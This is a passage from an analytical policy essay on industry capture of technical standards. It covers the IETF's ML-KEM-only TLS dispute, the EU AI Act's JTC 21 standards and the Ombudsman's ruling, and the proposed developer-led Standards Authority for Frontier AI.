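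The critics also have a technical case that does not depend on anyone's view of the NSA. Wouters summarised it as the argument that having a failsafe is better than having none and adds almost no overhead. New software tends to contain mistakes, and a message to the third last call, *WG Last Call* (2026), argued that dropping the elliptic curve removes protection against bugs in the new code as well as against new mathematical attacks. The objectors worry that if someone breaks ML-KEM, every recorded connection that relied on it alone will become readable at once, though Ivezic notes that none of them claims it is broken today.

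Publication matters in itself because many buyers treat any RFC as an IETF endorsement. Tanja Lange, another co-author of the Dual EC history, raised this objection. Two days before the third call closed, she wrote that nobody had addressed any of her concerns.

### The defenders' case

The draft is informational, so it would not become an IETF standard. It describes how to use ML-KEM alone, for those who choose to. In the "Recommended" column of the public registry of TLS options, ML-KEM alone has an N and X25519MLKEM768 has a Y. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, adds that OpenSSL supports ML-KEM alone but leaves it off by default. Both ends of a connection have to change their settings to use it.

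The IETF defines N to mean only that it has made no statement about whether the option is suitable. Participants discussed a D, for "discouraged", which would have been a warning.

Companies already sell software that uses ML-KEM alone, and the registry lists its code numbers. Wouters argued that the IETF could attach warnings only by publishing a document. O-RAN and IEEE 802.11, which write specifications for mobile networks and Wi-Fi, sent statements supporting publication, and the mobile standards body 3GPP asked for stable references. This support is good evidence of demand beyond the NSA, but it does not show that using ML-KEM alone is wise.

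Dukhovni, who had supported adoption in 2025, complained that public campaigns had undermined the third call by soliciting "votes" from people who had never taken part. If so, people joined late on both sides, and the chairs had a reason to look beyond the number of people on each side. Rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, so February's count of 22 against 21 does not determine whether the group reached it.

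Wouters responded to the objection about the NSA by saying that ML-KEM came out of an open international competition and that other governments rely on it. Wouters thought the case against publication rested largely on personal opinions about risk and trust that others in the group did not share. That is a fair answer to an objection based only on the NSA's history, but a poor one to the case for a second layer, which is an ordinary engineering argument about what happens when one part fails. Wouters addressed that argument separately, pointing out that hybrids add some complexity and will lose much of their value once quantum computers can break elliptic curves.

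### The US agencies' statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate press release, the NSA (2026) told operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum methods and to require CNSA 2.0 in new purchases.

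Neither text names a weakened algorithm. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), NIST did not name one the next day either. Soghoian understands that the people briefed on the discoveries have had to promise secrecy.

Outsiders have tried to infer the rest from the NSA's technical guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, while still allowing P-384 and RSA, an older method, as stopgaps. Valsorda infers that the common 256-bit curves, including the one in X25519MLKEM768, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Latacora considers this probable. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the new list might look the same without any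 discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, says the company was briefed. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Prince tells readers to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which fits poorly with the idea that only the smaller curves are affected.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness for over a decade. This is speculation, based partly on the NSA's choice of curves in 2015.

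If Valsorda is right, the most popular hybrid offers less protection than its users thought. In the earlier example, if the curve is certain to fail, the hybrid's risk rises from 1% to 5%, the same as the unchanged risk of ML-KEM alone. A hybrid with a larger curve might still be safer than ML-KEM alone. But the objectors want a second layer precisely because a trusted method can suddenly lose strength, and AI systems have also begun to produce new results on the mathematics behind ML-KEM. If the same systems can attack both layers, the two risks are no longer independent and the hybrid's benefit shrinks again.

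The guidance also says that anyone who needs a hybrid should follow RFC 10024, the published version of the IETF's hybrid standard. Valsorda, who in 2025 supported adopting the ML-KEM draft, reads this as approval of X25519MLKEM768 and as a sign that the NSA had opposed hybrids only for simplicity. But the IESG notice for that standard lists three hybrids, including one that uses P-384, so it is unclear from the guidance's wording which the NSA meant. Because the NSA accepts at least one hybrid, it is harder to argue that the agency is determined to remove the second layer. This also weakens the defenders' claim that some buyers must use ML-KEM alone, though CNSA 2.0 remains the purchasing rule.

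### Applying the tests for capture

Nothing in the record meets the test for subversion. The draft's security section explains that a hybrid stays secure if one component fails, so users can find out what they give up by using ML-KEM alone. The test would be met if the NSA knew of a flaw in ML-KEM and wanted the other layer of encryption removed for that reason. Nobody has produced evidence of this, though the messages on a mailing list could not rule it out.

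It is impossible to tell from the IETF's records whether vendors dominated, because participants sign up as individuals and the published list from 2025 gives names without employers. Others could check Bernstein's claim about the NSA's suppliers name by name. Even if it is right, the fact that companies share a customer does not prove that their engineers were following instructions when they supported the draft.

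The refusals over paragraphs, formats and links look bad and come close to procedural capture, but they did not decide the outcome. Wouters eventually replied on the substance, and the draft failed its first last call while Bernstein's complaints were still pending. Some objections also changed the text. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM passes raw output from one side's random-number generator to the other, which is dangerous if the generator has a trapdoor. The chairs added a warning that cites research on attacking TLS through Dual EC. Muhammad Usama Sardar, an earlier critic, said a revision had resolved his technical objections.

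The July decision is harder to judge. Lange says her objections went unanswered, and Nadim Kobeissi maintained a blocking objection about how securely the parts of the protocol combine. The chairs may have had good reasons to think the group had dealt with both, but they have not published those reasons or said whom they counted among the seven in ten. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether they applied the IETF's test or took a vote among people they had chosen. Ivezic, who thinks publication is defensible, makes much the same criticism.

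The evidence for capture in the full sense is mixed. A safer alternative is clearly feasible, since most large sites already use it. The NSA's purchasing rules also helped create demand for the draft. Wouters named reliance on US government standards as the main reason people wanted the draft. But it is doubtful whether an optional document without a recommendation departs from the purpose of TLS, and there is little sign of a lasting tilt toward ML-KEM alone. The same working group put the hybrid on the standards track and recommended it, and the IETF's standard for encrypted email allows lattice encryption only in hybrids. The case for capture would be much stronger if the IETF later recommended ML-KEM alone, or withdrew its recommendation of the hybrid, while the objections still had no published answer.

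## Who writes the European Union's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC publish neither the membership list nor the minutes of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Outsiders therefore cannot count who took each side in its debates, as they can by reading the TLS working group's public e-mails. Most of what the public knows about JTC 21's members comes from *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group critical of corporate lobbying. The group later took its complaints to the European Ombudsman, who ruled on them in November 2026.

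### Who drafts and who votes

Individual experts write the drafts in JTC 21's five working groups. People join through their national body. National delegations vote on the drafts and decide strategy, and each national body settles its position beforehand in a "mirror committee" at home.

EU law gives four organisations the right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. They cannot vote, but some influence the drafting. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while the environmental organisation mostly just follows the work. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000, but this has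 to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

### Counting the experts

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21. It added others whose colleagues had named them in posts, and a few it found through conference biographies and similar pages. This produced 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
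| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The 55% in the study's main finding combines companies and consultancies. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm every name. They saw no reason to expect some groups to advertise their membership more than others. That seems optimistic, since a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from mentioning the committee than a civil servant.

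The committee is also larger than the sample. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives over 300, from more than 20 countries. If the committee had exactly 200 experts at the time of the study, the study missed 57 of them, and companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the total.

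Totals of more than 1,000 experts probably include members of the national mirror committees. Committees of 50 people in each of 20 countries would reach that number, though most of those people would never draft anything for JTC 21. The study also mentions almost 1,000 organisations and individuals, but they had expressed interest in a separate process, the code of practice for general-purpose models.

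In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied the majority of participants. But in its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say in that reply how many people answered, and the results are on a platform that only participants can open.

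Consultants might explain the difference. If they described themselves as independents, the study's sample would also have a majority who don't come from companies, at 89 of the 143 people (62%). Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them, so neither figure shows how many people speak for industry.

More than half of the 54 company representatives named came from European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from US firms, roughly as many as came from civil society.

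### Teams, employers and national delegations

Large companies have a clearer advantage in staff time. Gornet (2025), *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, reports that experts from large companies tend to work in teams. Academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part. *Generative AI and international standardization* points out that full-time standards staff also know from experience how to use the procedures, which widens the gap. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

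A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case on the record, in which one company's expert defended a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation. Participants hear only a speaker's name and country during meetings, so a chair judging how widely an objection is shared could easily count one company several times.

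The companies are well represented in the mirror committees too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places in the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The Dutch committee included more Philips branches than civil society organisations. Membership is a poor measure of how much someone contributes, though. An officer in one national committee estimated that twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote anything.

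Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, but can influence the discussion that leads to it. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission said that the national body organising a plenary chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the one after Dublin. Letting these companies host or sponsor plenaries looks careless, but it is weak evidence that they influenced the text of the standards.

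### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best evidence about a particular text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42, the international AI committee. An expert who worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Companies that already followed it would then have had little new to do.

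ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit for the Act because it deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. It also treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects some disabled applicants. A company that considers only its own risk could weigh the chance of complaints against the profit from the system and decide to do nothing. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants matters even if none of them complains.

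The companies lost the main argument, and JTC 21's experts agreed to start their own project. They would go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. The European standard for that duty is now EN 18286.

But the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay to keep the work at the international level, but the study contains no proof of this. The Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard also became the editor of JTC 21's version.

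Companies also had early influence through other international texts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. It found a named editor for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. The four organisations with a guaranteed place at JTC 21 have no automatic place at SC 42, and would need roughly twice the resources to attend both. The expert who worked on both committees said nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to fit it to a law.

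### Speeding up the drafting

The lost year mattered because the whole programme was late. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC said the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to act, and in October 2025 they adopted measures that let a draft skip the formal vote if its enquiry succeeded and gave the most delayed drafts to a small drafting group. Some of the committee's experts protested.

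A small drafting group could help or harm the balance of interests. A company with employees in seven delegations gains little from the other six if only one of its employees can join the group. But civil society experts have no vote later, so their best chance to influence a standard is while it is being written, and any left out of the group lose much of that chance. Skipping the formal vote hurts them less directly, since it takes a decision away from national bodies where they have few seats.

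CEN and CENELEC have since adopted EN 18286 and sent the risk management draft to enquiry. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

### The Commission's power to refuse

The main safeguard against a weak standard from a committee is the Commission's power not to cite it. The Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction* is the legal basis for taking that power seriously. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building, and the Irish courts needed to know what a harmonised standard required of the stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. It reasoned in part that the Commission starts, manages and monitors the process.

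In January 2025 the European Commission nevertheless said it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC wrote or how they worked. It later explained that it had meant only the drafting, and listed reforms it had made since the ruling. The list included a new template for its requests, guidance for the officials who check standards, and its handbook on standardisation, though the handbook dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

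The Commission does check the drafts in some detail. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of technical detail, with the scope of the standards and with the way they fitted together. For the final assessment, the European Commission plans to use its own staff and a checklist that it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Among other things, the officials will check that:

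- the requirements are consistent with EU law and do not just repeat it
- the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices
- other people can reproduce the tests and get objective results
- the requirements concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company

The Commission also avoids a conflict of interest by using its own staff. The consultancy EY assessed earlier standards for the Commission and has several people on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that EY would not assess the AI standards.

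The checklist should catch many vague clauses, whether lobbying or honest disagreement produced them. It is less suited to catching a clear, repeatable test that measures too little. Refusing a standard also has worse consequences as December 2027 approaches, when the first high-risk duties start, so a committee that knows this has less reason to fear a refusal.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. Officials could open the committee's online membership list, but it showed only which national body had appointed each expert. The Commission, which is responsible for monitoring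 the committee, therefore could not tell from its own files how many of the experts worked for AI companies.

The group had complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before that answer arrived. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September with 13 questions. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law.

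In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission rejected most of the group's proposals. The Commission's own expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise. This objection is serious because the JTC 21 experts interviewed for Gornet and Herman (2024), *A peek into European standards making for AI*, agreed that there were too few experts to do the work. But it applies only to excluding people with a conflict of interest, and the group had also made the milder request to publish who employs them.

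The Commission defended keeping draft standards and meeting minutes confidential. It argued that they have no legal effect, so the Court's *Public.Resource.Org* ruling on access to finished standards does not cover them, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also noted that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

In a letter of 30 April titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the committee. But she asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from CEN and CENELEC.

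The decision, issued on 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. The official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The news release two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request rather than the finding.

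The request and the finding are compatible because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, while CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. The decision therefore clears the Commission of failing in its own duties but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, which had by then proposed a new law on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

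### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. According to the University of Birmingham, Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw want the Commission to use this power for "socio-technical" rules, which set providers' interests against other people's or attract serious political debate. The Commission would draft these rules through open public discussion, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would write the rest. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria for identifying socio-technical rules.

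The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also recommends common specifications to cover the safety and rights concerns that the standards leave out. It describes JTC 21's standards as mainly about procedure and documentation, and proposes a benchmarking institute to answer questions that the committee avoids or answers badly.

Yeung saw the committee's failure to deliver on time as an opportunity for the Commission to step in. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. It added that it might issue guidance to fill gaps.

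Yeung and Shaw make a good case that an elected legislature's executive, rather than a private committee, should answer for choices about discrimination. But a Commission-led process would still need technical knowledge, much of which companies hold. When the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model providers got dedicated workshops with the chairs while other participants did not. Common specifications would make it clearer who was responsible for a weak rule, but they would not by themselves prevent weak rules.

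### How far companies have weakened the standards

The evidence of vendor dominance is fairly strong, though it depends more on staff time, coordination and editing posts than on the disputed head count. There is much less evidence that companies have weakened the European standards. Corporate Europe Observatory shows who takes part and what insiders say about them, but it does not trace any weak clause in a JTC 21 draft to a company's proposal. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, where the companies' aim was clearest, the committee and the Commission both refused to accept the international text unchanged.

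The drafts seem to have been vague, but company pressure is not the only possible cause. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". Gornet argues instead that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. Gornet also warned that the trustworthiness framework, which was then meant to be the main standard for the Act, could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. That would suit companies, because they could choose their own tests, but it does not prove that they caused the vagueness.

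Successive drafts and the comments that led to each change would help distinguish between the two explanations, but CEN and CENELEC keep these documents confidential. Researchers can compare EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause to see how far the European text moved from the version the companies wanted. Without the comments, they could not tell who asked for each change or who resisted it.

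## Safety standards written by the AI developers

JTC 21's standards don't cover the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can build. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes regulating any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and notes that only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold.

These companies also hold most of the knowledge needed to write a standard for such models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside evaluators see a new model only if its developer agrees, and then only under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. This makes capture easier to attempt and harder to prove, because the developers may be the only people who know whether a stricter test was feasible.

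### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and lets them show that they comply by following a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which ran from September 2024 to July 2025. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write the text. Almost a thousand participants could comment on the drafts.

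Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up the code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The chairs also had a practical reason to meet providers, since they needed to know which tests a developer could run. But if a provider claims in a closed workshop that a test would cost too much, nobody with a different view is there to dispute it.

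The chairs published three drafts before the final text, so outsiders can compare the versions. The first, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that providers might also consider. Only four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The final text partly reversed this change by requiring signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but only those four automatically count as systemic.

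The March change saved providers work, but this does not prove that they caused it. The chairs also had a legal reason to make it, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate. The drafts do not show whose argument persuaded the chairs.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to judge whether the code was adequate. They accepted it in August 2025. If they had rejected it, the Commission could have written common rules instead. Signing was optional for developers. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As with harmonised standards, a company that opts out must show by other means that it complies.

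### Voluntary release standards in the United States

The US government has negotiated with developers without a comparable law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its most powerful models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted. President Trump also signed an executive order that month asking, but not requiring, developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models.

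*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 July, citing the *Financial Times*, that the government was negotiating standards that would build on the order. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for new models and clarify who could use those models in the United States and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week, but by mid-July public debate had turned to creating a permanent body.

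NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an obvious candidate to do the technical work. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommends making it the government's main institution for the safety of advanced models. But its position within the administration has been weak. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, during a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Replacing him removed a possible conflict of interest, but applying the same rule throughout CAISI would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

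In talks like these, the administration can reject terms it considers too weak, and the export controls gave companies a reason to take its objections seriously. But an administration that wants few rules can accept weak terms, and outside researchers have no draft to criticise when the negotiation is private.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent standards body on 14 July 2026. As Axios describes the plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and the ability to deceive. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Industry would fund the body, independent members would hold most of the board seats, and the body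 would answer to the US government.

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Google had already suggested a similar structure in June, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which cites FINRA and other industry-funded bodies that write binding rules subject to the "ultimate veto" of a government agency.

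Other developers wanted different arrangements. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum.

The Trump administration considered a version of the FINRA plan. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. A draft executive order circulated within the administration but then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

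The companies went ahead by themselves. On 9 September, OpenAI's global affairs chief promised to work on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

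Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce the standards. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

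The reported plan keeps much of Hassabis's technical programme but drops the government supervision. It is unclear whether the plan still includes the independent majority on the board and the later move to mandatory testing.

### What the SEC does for FINRA

Brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA, and its rules bind them with the force of law. Thomas explains the limits on its power:

1. A FINRA rule cannot take effect without government approval, so the SEC can turn down a proposal.
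2. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules, though it rarely edits them.
3. FINRA enforces the rules, and a firm that disagrees can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC's powers can influence FINRA even when the SEC does not use them. Thomas argues that a self-regulator under no pressure would do best to write one set of rules that met its legal obligations and then stop. It has a reason to do more if it expects that the government will otherwise write the next rule.

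Suppose developers dislike a slow, expensive test of whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and their standards body leaves it out. Without a supervisor, the test would stay out of the standard. A supervisor with the powers Thomas recommends could demand a proposal by a fixed date and impose its own rule if the proposal was inadequate.

The Authority would also lack FINRA's compulsory membership. A developer that disliked a rule could leave or never join, so the members would have to keep the rules acceptable to the least willing company they wanted to include. An agreement among competitors about when to release models could also lead to antitrust claims like the one against Allied Tube, the conduit maker that helped to pack a standards vote. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for work on safety.

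FINRA's record shows that having a supervisor does not guarantee strict enforcement. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, though it based its analysis on public records.

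FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If all 22 vote, the industry governors, voting together, need only two public governors for a majority. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from the public's priorities. Thomas would give an AI regulator's board a similar balance and require new independent governors to win majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independents. That requirement should produce governors the companies respect, but it also lets the companies reject anyone they expect to be strict.

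### The case for developer-led standards

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers can write rules faster than a government and know more about the subject. The EU's delays with its AI standards partly support the claim about speed, though industry also took part in that process. On expertise, Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. An industry-funded body could pay that much.

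Thomas also thinks a private board would be harder for politicians to control than a federal agency, because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. FINRA-style supervision limits this advantage, since a president could still pressure the supervisor. But if only the board could remove its members, the rules would have some protection from changes of administration.

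Competition among developers could help enforcement. The same rule costs some companies more than others, so Thomas expects at least one will usually want the body to enforce it. But as on any standards committee, rivalry does little to protect a rule that costs every company money.

The policy analyst Dean Ball went further in rejecting a single central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which he published in 2025, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Having several certifiers would avoid dependence on one agency's judgement, but it would also let developers choose the most lenient. To address this, Ball would keep the private bodies under government oversight. Even this proposal therefore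 includes an outside check that the Standards Authority, as reported, would lack.

A voluntary standard may still be better than waiting. Lehane says industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them, and wants Congress to pass such rules. The public gains if the Authority gets developers to test for a danger that some now ignore, even if the test is weaker than it should be.

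### The case against

In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Cofone (2026) argues that AI providers are taking over regulators' job of setting standards for the providers' own systems. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules. But it argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them, and says that developers have retreated from earlier safety commitments.

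Under Google's proposal for audits, auditors would at first check whether a company had followed the safety framework it had written for itself. A company that promised only a weak test and then ran it would pass. Google intends auditors to check compliance with shared standards once they exist, which makes it more important who writes them. Companies could also respond to findings and plan corrections before an audit report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the regulatory body. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it would also prevent the public from seeing how lenient the audits were.

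Companies can also gain influence through funding. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the funding because testing requires expensive staff and computing. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but would not let any industry money fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". This rule would stop developers from funding the writing of specifications such as those Appia plans. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's task as turning international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI. Appia intends its specifications to be open, so outsiders could at least check them.

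Thomas proposes a charge on companies that provide computing power, and these companies would pass it on to all their customers. No developer could then threaten to withdraw its contribution, though the largest developers would still indirectly pay much of the charge.

Developers can also influence which problems a standards body considers. Google would limit the new body to the most advanced models and their national security risks, and leave matters such as privacy and children's safety to other laws. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A narrow scope can help a new body do a few things well. But if the body never considers discrimination, for example, critics will have no weak clause on it to point to.

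Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez supports guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the complaint is plausible because large developers can more easily afford a fixed testing cost than small ones. The Authority's rules could be both too weak against the worst risks and too expensive for smaller rivals.

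Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear plan for making them mandatory, along with independent audits. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a voluntary body would lead to a law or replace one. OpenAI says it wants the law, but once such a body exists, a legislator who opposes regulation can argue that the industry has already dealt with the problem.

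### Who can refuse a weak text

| Arrangement | Who writes the text | Who outside the drafting can refuse it | What a developer can do about a strict text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, after consulting participants | The Commission and the AI Board | Decline to sign and show compliance another way |
| US release standards | The administration and developers, by negotiation | Nobody, though the administration can refuse to agree | Decline to take part |
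| Self-regulator with a federal supervisor, as Thomas proposes | The regulator's staff, with approval from its board | The supervisor | Contest how the regulator applies it, up to a federal court |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported | A body created by three developers | Nobody with formal power | Leave or never join, unless its charter says otherwise |

Some outsiders could limit the Authority without supervising it. A large customer could demand stricter tests in its contracts. States could regulate the auditors that the Authority plans to certify, though this would not improve the standard the auditors apply. Lehane endorsed a California bill, AB 1405, that would create rules for AI auditors, including rules on their independence. The bill had passed the legislature and was on its way to the governor when Lehane wrote in September.

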